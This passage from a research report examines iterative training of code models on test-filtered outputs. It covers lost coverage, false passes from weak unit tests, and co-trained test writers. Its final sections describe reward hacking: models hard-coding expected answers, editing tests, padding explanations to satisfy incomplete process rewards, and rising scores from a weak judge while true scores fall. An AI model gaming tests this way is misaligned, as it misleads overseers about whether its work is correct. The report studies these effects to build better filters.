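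Over successive rounds, the 7B model's pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k, so the model was becoming more accurate on average while losing its occasional successes on some problems. To find out why, the team repeated the experiment with two filters that stayed the same throughout. One accepted only answers that matched the known solution. The other was the 72B model, a stronger but still fallible judge.

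Pass@k at large k didn't fall with the known solutions, but with the 72B judge it fell much as it had when the small model judged itself. Since the 72B judge stayed the same between rounds, a deteriorating judge can't be the whole explanation. *Mind the Gap* attributes the decline to the model gradually concentrating on wrong answers that the filter accepts.

A made-up example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 5% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The judge accepts the right answer 60% of the time and the wrong one 90% of the time, perhaps because the mistake is common. If the model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by two thirds. After five rounds, the model is right 0.7% of the time, and its pass@64 on the problem has dropped from 96% to 36%. But pass@1 over the whole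 test may well have risen, because on most problems the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

The experiment used one small model and one set of maths problems. Its result is compatible with Wu and colleagues' finding that variety falls even when outputs are filtered using known solutions, because pass@k doesn't measure variety among correct answers.

Unit tests fall between the two filters, so ILF could also lose coverage on tasks where the tests miss a common mistake.

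### Does training add abilities or bring out existing ones?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether training on verified outputs lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning.

#### The case that nothing new appears

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning, giving each up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. The trained models did much better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

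The pattern was similar for code. The team tested one model, trained on 12,000 programming problems, on recent competition problems and extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP. The original models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. In a separate run on 2,000 maths problems, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell as training continued.

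Trained models sample less randomly, so they are less likely to find a rare solution. The team tested whether this explains the loss of coverage by raising a trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the original model's. Coverage improved slightly but remained below the original's, so reduced randomness accounts for only part of the loss.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) suggests that coverage might fail to grow because problems at the limit of what the model can do provide no successes to reinforce. Rare successes can be lost for a similar reason. Yue and colleagues' runs used eight attempts per problem, and a problem that the model solves 1% of the time has no successes in 92% of groups of eight. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the weights.

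#### Replies

One objection is that the original models' successes at large k, where each model gets many attempts, may include correct answers reached by bad reasoning. *Learning from Less* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues (2025), who count an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct, and conclude that training expands reasoning ability. Yue and colleagues' manual checks suggest that correct answers reached by bad reasoning matter little for school maths. For AIME 2024, a hard maths competition, they could check only about half a dozen rarely solved problems per model, too few to settle the question.

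Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) replied differently in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, by building an artificial task in which they knew everything the model had seen. A small model learned rules for replacing short strings of letters with single letters, one replacement at a time. It then had to reduce long strings to a target letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

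At the two hardest levels, the original model solved none of the 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, it solved such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several replacements into one valid step, a technique absent from its earlier training. Qwen3-4B showed the same effect when trained to simplify logic circuits. At four difficulty levels with 40 problems each, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts per problem. The starting model rarely succeeded at these levels, even in 1,024 attempts.

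Their other finding is less promising for ILF. Rejection fine-tuning, a form of filtered self-training, improved faster than reinforcement learning at first and then levelled off. The model also learned shortcuts, but many were invalid steps that happened to appear in successful attempts, because fine-tuning copies the whole attempt.

GRPO can discourage them because it also uses failures. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts and 4 succeed, and an invalid step appears in 3 of the successes and all 12 failures. Fine-tuning on the successes reinforces the step three times. GRPO's update for the step has the same sign as

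(share of successes with the step) − (share of failures with the step) = 3/4 − 12/12 = −1/4

so the step becomes less likely. ILF has the same weakness as rejection fine-tuning, since it trains on whole programs that passed. However, a person who reads the code can point out an odd step that the tests would accept.

#### How much new ability do released models have?

Yang tested this on the 20 released models, giving each model and its original version eight attempts per problem. Yang splits any gain in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers within the length limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original finished all eight times but always got wrong. Yang subtracts from the third part the problems that only the original could solve.

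Solving new problems contributed at most 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. This is small given how generous the definition is, since a problem that the original model solves 5% of the time has a 66% chance of looking unsolved after eight attempts. Yang examined 121 physics problems that only a trained model had solved. The original solved 87 of them when it got 56 more attempts. The trained model failed to solve another 22 when it tried again, and in 9 cases the answers differed only in form, which left three problems.

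Defenders of reinforcement learning often cite ProRL, a 2025 method that trains for much longer than usual and reportedly expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's 20 models included its successor, ProRL v2. When ProRL v2 could write answers as long as those in training, its physics gain came entirely from finishing more answers. Across all 20 models, longer training had almost no correlation with solving new problems. However, the definition of a new problem excludes those on which the original model ran out of space in some attempts. If those counted, new problems would contribute 6.7 points to ProRL v2's gain.

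Length limits may also explain much of the apparent conflict with Abdulsalam and colleagues, who made problems hard by ensuring that the step-by-step solution wouldn't fit within the limit. With more space, the original model might have solved some of them step by step, and the trained model's advantage would be, in Yang's terms, finishing within the limit. Even so, the trained model's combined steps were new. Training can evidently teach a model a shorter method, which is a real ability, without extending what it could solve given unlimited space.

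In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a trained model is needed to reproduce its gains. Reinforcement learning had raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems. The team had the original model write the answers, but replaced its top-ranked token with the trained model's wherever the two differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. Making the original model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, recovered 35% of the gain on its own.

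So the original model could already write most of each successful answer and needed guidance at only a few points. This fits the view that training mainly brings out existing abilities, although the original model may have been unable to make the right decisions at those points on its own.

#### Where ILF fits

On balance, methods that learn from a model's own attempts seem mostly to make existing abilities more dependable. ILF also uses outside feedback, so it is more like distillation, where a model trains on a stronger model's answers. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7B model beat the original model at every k they tested, so outside information can widen coverage.

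ILF's results don't show whether it makes outputs less varied. The code model's pass@10 rose, but models trained with reinforcement learning usually beat their base models at ten attempts too. Sampling a few hundred programs per task from CodeGen-Mono before and after ILF would test this, and it would take little compute because the programs are short and there were only 100 test tasks.

### What can be done about it?

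The most direct remedy is to choose more varied training data. Qin, Liu and Liu (2025) tested this in *DIVE*, a version of iterative DPO that they ran for up to six rounds on Mistral 7B. DIVE samples more answers per question and keeps those from every earlier round. From this pool, it discards outliers, which tend to be poor answers, and then picks answers that differ from one another as much as possible.

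The table compares DIVE with ordinary iterative DPO, using 50 new samples per question in each round. Variety is measured among correct answers, and each row gives results from the method's best round.

| Problems and method | Distinct word sequences | Variety of meaning | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, ordinary | 0.309 | 0.106 | 71.8% | 97.5% |
| GSM8K, DIVE | 0.448 | 0.152 | 72.2% | 97.2% |
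| MATH, ordinary | 0.612 | 0.228 | 18.6% | 60.6% |
| MATH, DIVE | 0.692 | 0.273 | 19.4% | 58.6% |

DIVE increased variety by 13% to 45%, with no loss of accuracy on a single attempt. But coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 50 attempts, didn't improve. It had almost no room to rise on GSM8K and was two points lower on MATH. Answers can therefore become much more varied in wording and meaning without the model solving more problems. DIVE doesn't remedy lost coverage, though its extra variety may be useful to someone who wants several different solutions to choose from.

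Sampling more answers did not make outputs more varied without careful selection. Under ordinary DPO, sampling 50 answers per question instead of 10 reduced the share of distinct word sequences on GSM8K from 0.345 to 0.309. Selection alone raised the share to 0.440, close to the full DIVE method's 0.448, so most of DIVE's benefit on this measure came from choosing answers that differ from each other.

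In theory, keeping old programs should still help over many rounds. If each new model in the earlier derivation reproduces all the programs kept so far, round t multiplies variety by 1 − 1/(Nt²) instead of 1 − 1/N, because each new batch is a smaller share of the kept programs. With ten programs kept per round, 86% of the variety remains after five rounds, compared with 59% when each round discards the old programs. On average, it never falls below about 84%, however many rounds there are.

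Other remedies change how the model is trained or sampled. Yue and colleagues increased the number of attempts per problem during reinforcement learning from 8 to 32, which improved coverage slightly but not enough to match the original model. A KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably.

With 256 attempts, the token-borrowing method solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with 61.4% for the fully trained model. All of its answers in the main test opened with "Alright", so this kind of uniformity evidently doesn't prevent broad coverage. The drawback is that both models must run at every step, and Zhang and colleagues present the method as a way to study training rather than a practical tool.

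A team repeating ILF on code could start by keeping more refinements per task. Judging by the pass rates in the original experiment, each task with any passing refinements had about nine on average, and the original researchers used only one of these. Keeping several would have required no more human feedback, but refinements of the same faulty program, guided by the same comment, may be nearly identical. Getting different algorithms would probably require annotators to criticise two or three different failed programs per task, which would cost more. A team with a fixed budget would have to weigh that against getting feedback on new tasks.

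## How many wrong programs pass the tests, and what does training on them do?

Between a few per cent and more than half of the programs that pass a benchmark's tests are wrong, depending on the tests, the model and the difficulty of the task. Training still seems to work well when the filter's errors are random. There is less evidence on faults that the tests always miss, and it is less reassuring. Repeated ILF would carry those faults from one round to the next.

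### A false pass with three tests

Suppose an MBPP-style task is to write a function that determines whether a year is a leap year. The three tests check for "yes" on 2024, "no" on 2023 and "yes" on 2000. A program that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three, but it wrongly returns "yes" for 1900, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400.

If the model wrote this program on its first attempt, no critic would read it. If the refinement model wrote it while repairing a worse program, it could end up in the training set as an example of a good answer.

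Extra tests help only if they trigger the fault. This program gives the wrong answer for 3 years in every 400, so 100 tests on randomly chosen years would miss the fault 47% of the time, while a single test on 1900 always catches it.

This is an ordinary mistake that the tests happen to miss. Programs that pass by targeting the tests, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers, are a different problem.

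### The same problem in automated program repair

Program repair researchers ran into false passes years before anyone trained language models this way. Their tools tried many small edits to a buggy program and kept any edit, or patch, that made the program pass all the tests. This resembles ILF's repair and filtering steps, without the written feedback.

GenProg, one of the best-known program-repair tools, had reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the patches and found that only 2 of the 105 bugs had a correct patch. For 37 of the 55 bugs reportedly fixed, no patch gave the right output even on the test inputs, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error.

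Most of the patches that passed the tests just removed functionality. Deleting a feature that crashes stops the crash, and weak tests don't detect that the feature is missing. Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only remove functionality, and it produced correct patches for 3 bugs, one more than GenProg did.

GenProg found no patches at all when it was rerun with added tests that exposed the bad ones. One likely reason is that its edits could rarely produce a correct program. Stricter tests reject wrong programs, but the repair method must still be able to generate correct ones. ILF is better placed to do so, because a language model can write almost any repair and a person has explained what is wrong.

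Also in 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, studied 998 buggy programs from an introductory C course. Each assignment had two independent sets of tests, so the tools could repair a program using one set and the researchers could check the patch against the other. The typical patch that passed all the instructor's tests passed only 75% of the held-out ones. Patches improved when the tests used for repair covered more of the program's behaviour.

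When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was more likely to break something than to fix it. ILF could have the same problem because its annotators pick failed programs that look easy to correct, although human advice guides its repairs. The students' own fixes also overfitted to the tests, so having a person write the repair doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

### How often do benchmark tests accept wrong programs?

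*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which describes a system for programming contests, includes a manual audit of programs that passed the tests. For each set of tests, the AlphaCode team chose 50 problems that a one-billion-parameter model had solved and read one passing program for each.

| Tests | Average tests per problem | Passing programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
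|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | Not applicable |
| CodeContests, original tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, after strengthening | 204 | 4% | 46% |

The 60% for APPS has a margin of error of about 14 points because each row covers only 50 programs. The model was also small and made many attempts at each problem, from 200 on HumanEval to a million on CodeContests, so wrong programs had many chances to pass the tests.

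ReST-EM's coding experiment also used APPS problems, and its scores fell after the first round. False passes in the training data may have contributed to that decline, alongside overfitting. However, PaLM 2 was a much stronger model, made only 64 attempts per problem, and was given only introductory problems.

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, extended HumanEval from about 10 tests per task to 764 and scored 26 models on both versions. The last two columns below are calculated from the two pass rates and show how many wrong programs passed the original tests, assuming the longer version catches every wrong program.

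| Model | Pass@1, original tests | Pass@1, extended tests | Share of passing programs that are wrong | Share of wrong programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder, 1.3B | 10.0% | 7.9% | 21% | 2% |
| CodeGen, 6B | 27.7% | 23.6% | 15% | 5% |
| Code Llama, 34B | 52.0% | 43.1% | 17% | 16% |
| ChatGPT | 69.4% | 62.5% | 10% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 14% | 51% |

The last column rises steeply as models improve. A weak model's wrong programs often crash or compute something quite different, so almost any test catches them. GPT-4's mistakes were subtler, and about half of its wrong programs passed the tests, although that figure comes from only 39 wrong programs. Tests that work well as a filter in round one could therefore be too weak for the better model in round five.

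MBPP+ is a version of MBPP with 35 times as many tests, according to *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024), a paper on open code models. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used both extended benchmarks to estimate how often a model would be right if it kept sampling until a program passed the original tests. Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, mainly because some tasks had poor tests.

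That pattern is much clearer than in the table above, probably because the two calculations weight tasks differently. Pass rates count every program, so easy tasks supply most of the passes, while sampling until a program passes counts each task once. ILF's code experiment also used one training program per task, so Stroebl and colleagues' result is the better guide to it, and that result is bad news for a small model like CodeGen-Mono. They also found that false passes followed style instructions, such as those on naming and comments, less well than correct programs did, so training on them might harm style too.

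Weak tests seem to have remained a problem in 2025. In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) wrote new tests for 26,600 contest problems. They compared these with existing tests on programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, using the contest websites' verdicts as the truth. The new tests raised precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, by 11 percentage points on average and by up to 40 points on harder problems.

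### Why hard tasks produce more false passes

Suppose a model writes a correct program for some task with probability α, and correct programs always pass. A wrong program passes with probability ε. Out of everything the model writes, a share α is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − α)ε is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is therefore

(1 − α)ε / (α + (1 − α)ε)

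The table applies this to 1,000 programs for a single task.

| Chance of a correct program (α) | Correct programs | False passes at ε = 2% | Share of accepted programs that are wrong, ε = 2% | The same, ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 2% | 5% |
| 20% | 200 | 16 | 7% | 17% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 28% | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 66% | 83% |

Tests that catch 98% of wrong programs are reliable on a task that the model solves half the time. But on a task that it solves 1% of the time, two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong, because the 2% of wrong programs that the tests miss outnumber the correct ones.

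Taking more samples doesn't change the expected share for a given task, but it adds tasks that would otherwise have contributed nothing. If a model can't solve a task at all and ε is 2%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 30 wrong programs will pass. The task then enters the training set with a wrong answer.

The 45% figure is correct only if the tests are equally good on every task. If they instead accepted 20% of wrong programs on a tenth of the tasks and none on the rest, the average would still be 2%, but only about 10% of unsolvable tasks would produce a false pass. The second case is probably more realistic, since Stroebl and colleagues found that a subset of tasks produced most of the false passes.

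*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to maths problems and checks its prediction with human experts. The paper groups problems by how many attempts the model needed to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer. The experts judged 28% of accepted answers wrong when the model needed two attempts, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Two language models that did the same check found far fewer errors (24% and 13% in the last group), so an audit by a model alone could underestimate how many accepted answers are wrong.

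The trend is what the formula predicts, but the levels may not apply to code, where lucky guesses are less likely to pass.

### Does the problem grow in later rounds of ILF?

The tasks left over for a second round of ILF are probably harder, so false passes should make up a larger share of that round's training data. This is an inference from the formula, and nobody seems to have measured it.

In the code experiment, about 19% of refinements passed the tests. If ε, the share of wrong programs that pass, was between 2% and 5%, roughly 7 to 17 of the 78 programs in the training set were wrong. With ε at 2%, false passes would have made up about 9% of accepted refinements. If the share of correct refinements then fell from 17% to 5% in round two, that figure would rise to 28%.

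ILF's method of choosing tasks has the opposite effect. A task goes to the critics only if all 30 first attempts fail its tests. If one wrong program in five passed those tests, all 30 would fail only about 0.1% of the time, so the tasks with the weakest tests rarely reach the critics. For the 50 tasks left for round two, every refinement in round one had also failed, so their tests are probably stricter still.

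On the other hand, tests are less likely to catch a refined program with one fault left than a first attempt with three, just as they miss GPT-4's mistakes more often than CodeGen's. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

A team could check whether the share of false passes changes from round to round by saving every accepted refinement and running it on MBPP+. Reading a sample of the programs would show whether MBPP+ misses anything important. For round one, this means checking 78 short programs.

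The same check would be useful for the main result, the ten-point rise in pass@1. Chen and colleagues measured it with MBPP's own tests, so the scores before and after training probably both include some false passes, and the true gain may be somewhat larger or smaller.

### Training when the filter errs at random

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, deliberately corrupted MBPP test results during reinforcement learning. They trained several models with GRPO on 374 tasks, rewarding each program for the share of its three tests that it passed. They scored the models on 90 other tasks, using the real test results.

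The errors came in four patterns. The table shows the average reward at the end of training when the error rate was 10%. The reward is roughly the share of tests passed, minus a small penalty for answers in the wrong format.

| What the team flipped from pass to fail, or the reverse | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| Every result for a whole batch of programs | 0.883 | 0.895 |
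| One test's result for every program in the batch | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| Every result for an individual program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Individual results, independently | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Before training, Qwen3 scored 0.487 and GLM4 scored 0.609, so both models kept nearly all of their gains. The ranking of the patterns is uncertain because several rows come from only one or two runs.

The team tested whole-batch errors most thoroughly, with three to six runs of Qwen3 at each rate. The average loss was under 1 point at error rates up to 20%. The 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. The average loss was about 2 points at 30%, and performance dropped substantially at 40%.

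Whole-batch errors do so little damage because the correct updates outweigh the reversed ones. GRPO scores each program relative to its batch, so flipping every result reverses the update. If this happens 20% of the time, 80% − 20% = 60% of the original push remains on average. In general, an error rate of p leaves 1 − 2p of the push, which reaches zero at 50%. The errors cancel out because the team drew new ones each time a task came up.

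ILF doesn't have that protection. It filters its programs once, and a wrong program that gets through stays in the training set until the round ends. It also trains only on accepted programs, most of which come from a pool where failures are far more common. If 19% of refinements are correct and the filter makes random errors in 10% of its decisions, about 32% of the accepted refinements will be wrong. The tolerance that Plesner and colleagues found therefore can't be assumed to apply to ILF.

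Researchers disagree about whether noise is harmless in reinforcement learning. Plesner and colleagues cite a 2026 rebuttal by Zhu and Kang, who argue that it hurts performance. A decline during training doesn't necessarily mean the filter is faulty. Even when the test results were uncorrupted, Llama 3.1 8B reached a reward of 0.658 and then fell to 0.505.

### Faults that the tests always miss

The leap-year program's three tests wrongly accept it every time. When test errors are random, a correct program still earns more than a wrong one on average, so training can still favour the correct one. Here both earn full marks however often the model tries, so the test results don't favour the correct one. Training on these results is an example of convergence to a biased verifier, with the tests as the verifier.

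If the tests miss one common mistake and catch all the others, the average error rate ε may be tiny on the first model's programs but grow as training removes the other mistakes. The model might also learn a general habit, such as ignoring special cases, from wrong programs that pass.

Plesner and colleagues say that their random errors don't model persistent blind spots. They came closer to modeling them by replacing the real tests with a judge, a language model that read the code and predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3 8B ended at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

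This looks like a model learning to produce outputs that a faulty judge accepts. But each result comes from a single run. The smaller judge had lower precision as well as different error patterns, so the comparison can't separate the effect of consistent errors from the effect of more errors.

The most direct comparison of weak and strong tests is by He and colleagues, who trained models with existing tests and with their own stronger ones. The stronger tests gave better models both when training on accepted programs and when using reinforcement learning. The errors in real tests are the same every time, so this is evidence that consistent errors matter in training. It doesn't show how the damage builds up over successive rounds.

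An experiment by Rao and colleagues is closer to ILF in that it repairs failed answers. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of accepted and rejected maths answers, varying the number of attempts at each problem.

| Method | Training pairs | Average score on five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 17.9 |
| 2 attempts per problem | 5,246 | 21.7 ± 0.5 |
| 4 attempts | 9,692 | 21.1 ± 0.8 |
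| 8 attempts | 13,224 | 20.6 ± 0.5 |
| 16 attempts | 16,241 | 20.7 ± 0.3 |
| 2 attempts, then a repair if both fail | 6,197 | 22.2 ± 0.5 |

Tripling the data by making more attempts lowered the score by about a point. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to lucky guesses, which are more common among answers that took many attempts to find. They also prove that learning such rare answers requires a larger change to the model, even if every answer is right, so lucky guesses may not be the only cause.

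The repair method did best, though its lead over two plain attempts is within the noise. It showed the model the correct final answer and asked it to fix its reasoning. A second check removed the final answer from each repair and kept the repair only if the model could work out the answer again from the remaining reasoning. When the team corrupted 20% of the labels, this method held up well but the 16-attempt version did not. That is encouraging for ILF, although ILF samples 30 refinements per task, so it loses some of the benefit of making few attempts.

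He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers in *Bridging Generation and Training* and noted that few studies of training data for code change one property of the data while keeping the model and everything else the same. For ILF, such a study would train copies of one model on equal-sized sets of refinements, each with a different share of false passes.

### Writing stronger tests

If a task has a trusted solution, generating more tests is fairly easy. A script produces new inputs, the trusted solution supplies the expected outputs, and any program whose outputs differ fails. The AlphaCode team randomly altered existing inputs and kept a new test only if 30 correct solutions gave the same output. This, along with dropping problems that had too few tests, cut the share of passing programs that were wrong from 62% to 4%.

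The choice of tests matters more than their number. Liu and colleagues found that 16 well-chosen tests per task worked almost as well as all 764. ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 65.2% with the short set and to 63.4% with the full one. The most useful way to choose tests was to keep those that other models' wrong programs had failed.

The HardTests dataset, by He and colleagues, applies a similar idea before any program has failed. A language model first describes several flawed solutions to a problem, then writes code to generate inputs that would break them. For the leap-year task, it might describe the divide-by-4 shortcut and generate century years. Other generators produce random inputs across the allowed range and inputs for each possible type of answer. The team then runs up to eight human-written solutions to get the expected outputs, and uses those outputs only if at least two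 solutions largely agree.

Finding some faults requires this kind of targeting. In one of the paper's examples, a program must compute the total distance from every point in a branching network to its root. A slow method works well on random networks, which are usually shallow, and runs out of time only when the points form one long chain. Random inputs would almost never include such a chain.

Trusted solutions aren't always correct, though. Liu and colleagues found faults in the reference solutions to 18 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. One of these solutions, a date checker, rejected 31 December 1999 because it was missing a pair of brackets. Tests built from that solution would reject correct programs and accept any with the same mistake.

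Automatically generated tests can also make worse filters than tests written by people. In the program repair study, Smith and colleagues generated one set of tests to exercise every branch of a reference solution. Patches built with those tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches built with the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. The instructor had worked from the task description and chosen an input for each kind of case, which may be why those tests guided repairs better.

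A team running ILF on MBPP could easily generate extra tests from the benchmark's reference solutions. But stricter tests would leave fewer refinements to train on, and there were already only 78. The team could make up for this by sampling more refinements, as long as the stricter tests kept false passes rare.

### Training the coder and the test writer together

When there is no trusted solution, a language model can write the tests as well as the code. *CodeT* (2022) had an OpenAI model write tests, then used them to choose among the model's own programs. Pass@1 rose by 7.4 points on introductory APPS problems, but the gains weren't significant on competition-level problems, where false passes are likely to be most common.

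Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to write both programs and tests, using a method called CURE. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests, and CURE runs every program on every test. A program's reward depends on how many of the task's existing, trusted tests it passes. CURE rewards a generated test for each wrong program it rejects, provided the test accepts every correct one. If the test rejects a correct program, CURE penalizes it for each wrong program it accepts.

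The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on 4,500 contest problems. Across five benchmarks, the share of generated tests that were correct rose by 37.8 percentage points on average. First-attempt accuracy rose by 5.3 points, and accuracy when using the generated tests to choose the best of 16 programs rose by 9.0 points. On MBPP, the 7B model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 66.3% to 70.2%.

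A single generated test was still a weak filter. In one comparison on the 14B model, wrong programs passed a correct test 36.5% of the time. If tests missed faults independently, a wrong program would pass 16 tests about once in ten million tries. But tests from the same model are likely to miss the same faults, so the real rate must be far higher.

The theory behind CURE makes the danger precise. Let p be the chance that a generated test is right. Let a be the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and b the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes every right test and fails every wrong one. Its average lead over a wrong program, per test, is

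μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b

If μ is positive, adding tests makes the correct program more likely to come out ahead. When a is 36.5%, b is 9.1% and 80% of the tests are right, μ is 0.49, well above zero.

μ can be negative when the model makes the same mistake in its programs and its tests. For example, if the model treats every fourth year as a leap year, it may write the divide-by-4 program and tests that expect "yes" for 1900. This program differs from the correct one only on century years, so it passes more tests than the correct one if most of the tests on century years are wrong. Generating more tests from the same model would then make choosing the wrong program more likely.

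CURE limits this risk during training because trusted tests decide which programs count as correct. Wang, Yang and colleagues also trained a separate 14B model without trusted tests, using rewards from a 4B test writer that CURE had already trained. After 150 steps, the gains were similar to those from trusted tests. The result is promising, but the test writer's own training had relied on trusted tests, and 150 steps may be too few for a shared blind spot to cause visible harm.

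The people who give feedback in ILF could notice a mistake that the coder and the tests share, but they read only programs that have failed. An easy improvement would be to turn their comments into tests. In the example of the three lowest positive numbers, the advice to disregard negatives and 0 would become a test with a zero and a negative number in the list. Such tests would help catch faults that a critic has already seen, but finding the leap-year mistake would require using part of the feedback budget to read programs that passed.

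## When does a model learn to exploit the tests?

A small share of programs in the training data that exploit their tests can teach a model to do the same. In the experiments so far, this behavior has increased most sharply when reinforcement learning followed. ILF doesn't use reinforcement learning, and people explain the faults it repairs, so a single round is fairly safe. The risk over many rounds depends largely on which model writes the refinements.

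### Accidents and exploits

The divide-by-4 leap-year program from the previous section passes its three tests by accident. A program that exploits the tests would instead check whether the year is 2024, 2023 or 2000 and return the expected answer for each, without using any rule about leap years.

Researchers usually call exploiting the tests "reward hacking", a broader term for earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In coding tasks, the model's program may return hard-coded answers, or attempt the task but treat the tested inputs as special cases. A model that can edit files may also alter the tests or the code that runs them.

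Hidden tests can't distinguish programs that are wrong by accident from programs that exploit the tests, because both pass the visible tests and fail others. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model check each program for values copied from the visible tests or answers that never change. The language model's agreement with human readers was moderate to substantial, so rates measured this way are approximate.

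The filter accepts both kinds, but a wrong rule about leap years helps on only one task, while copying expected answers works on any task whose tests the model can see.

### What exposes ILF, and what protects it

In ILF's code experiment, the prompt included one of the three tests, and the tests were the only automatic filter. A program that always returned the answer shown in the prompt would usually fail the other two tests, but it would pass if all three expected the same answer, as can happen with yes-or-no tasks.

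The refinement model could learn the withheld answers only from the feedback. When people criticised a failed program, Chen and colleagues paired it with its full set of tests, so a comment such as "this should return 6 for the second list" could have revealed a withheld answer. They checked that the feedback was correct, but that check would not rule out correct comments that leaked an answer.

Several features of ILF discourage the model from exploiting the tests. The critics explain what the program should do, which makes it easier for the refinement model to find a real solution. The model writes only a program, so it has no test file to edit. It also learns to imitate one selected repair per task, whereas reinforcement learning keeps searching for whatever earns the most reward.

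ILF never trains on first attempts, so it doesn't directly reinforce a first attempt that exploits the tests. It doesn't correct such an attempt either, because the critics read only attempts that fail the tests.

Refinements that exploit the tests are a bigger concern, because they are more likely to pass the filter. Suppose 1% of refinements are exploits and always pass, while the others pass 19% of the time, the average for refinements in the experiment. About 5% of the accepted refinements would then be exploits, or 4 of the 78 training programs. The 1% is made up, but the fivefold increase follows from the low pass rate of the other refinements.

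If a test contradicts the task description, every correct program fails, so the task goes to the critics. Only refinements that violate the description can then pass. ILF selects tasks that the model always fails, so it is likely to collect tasks with wrong tests while screening out tasks with weak ones. Annotators may have skipped some of the tasks with wrong tests.

### Does feedback on the process prevent exploitation?

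Chen and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that models could eventually write the feedback. They find this appealing partly because the training signal would be process-based, meaning it covers how the model reaches a result as well as the result itself. They write that such signals have been shown to reduce reward hacking and improve intermediate reasoning, but their own experiments didn't measure reward hacking.

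The work they cite supports only the second half of the claim. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on school maths. One learned from its own solutions that had reached the right final answer, a form of filtered self-training. Another imitated human-written solutions step by step, which Uesato and colleagues count as process-based.

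The two versions got the final answer wrong about equally often (23.5% and 22.3%). But among solutions with the right final answer, 19.8% of the first version's and 11.4% of the second's contained faulty reasoning. The size of that difference is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The first figure ranges from 8% to 32% and the second from 5% to 18%, depending on whether both raters or only one had to spot a mistake.

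Faulty reasoning behind a right answer resembles a false pass more than an exploit. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset was too limited to study certain safety problems. Their lowest rate of faulty reasoning, 3.4%, came from a method whose reward model (a network that scores solutions) was trained only on whether final answers were right. Good reasoning therefore didn't always require people to label the steps.

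Later reinforcement learning experiments address exploitation more directly. *MONA* (2025) reports that a model is less prone to multi-step reward hacking if it optimises each step separately, with approval from an overseer who considers the longer term. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a model to explain which features determined a decision. With an exact reward for the quality of the explanation, the model's score on unseen cases rose from 0.731 to 0.871. But when the reward checked only whether the listed features were sufficient, the model padded its lists, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. Models can evidently exploit feedback on the process too, if that feedback is incomplete.

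ILF is only partly process-based, because its critics comment on a finished program and the tests then check the repaired program by its results. A person would probably notice a hard-coded answer, but nobody reads the repaired programs that go into training.

### How often do recent models exploit tests?

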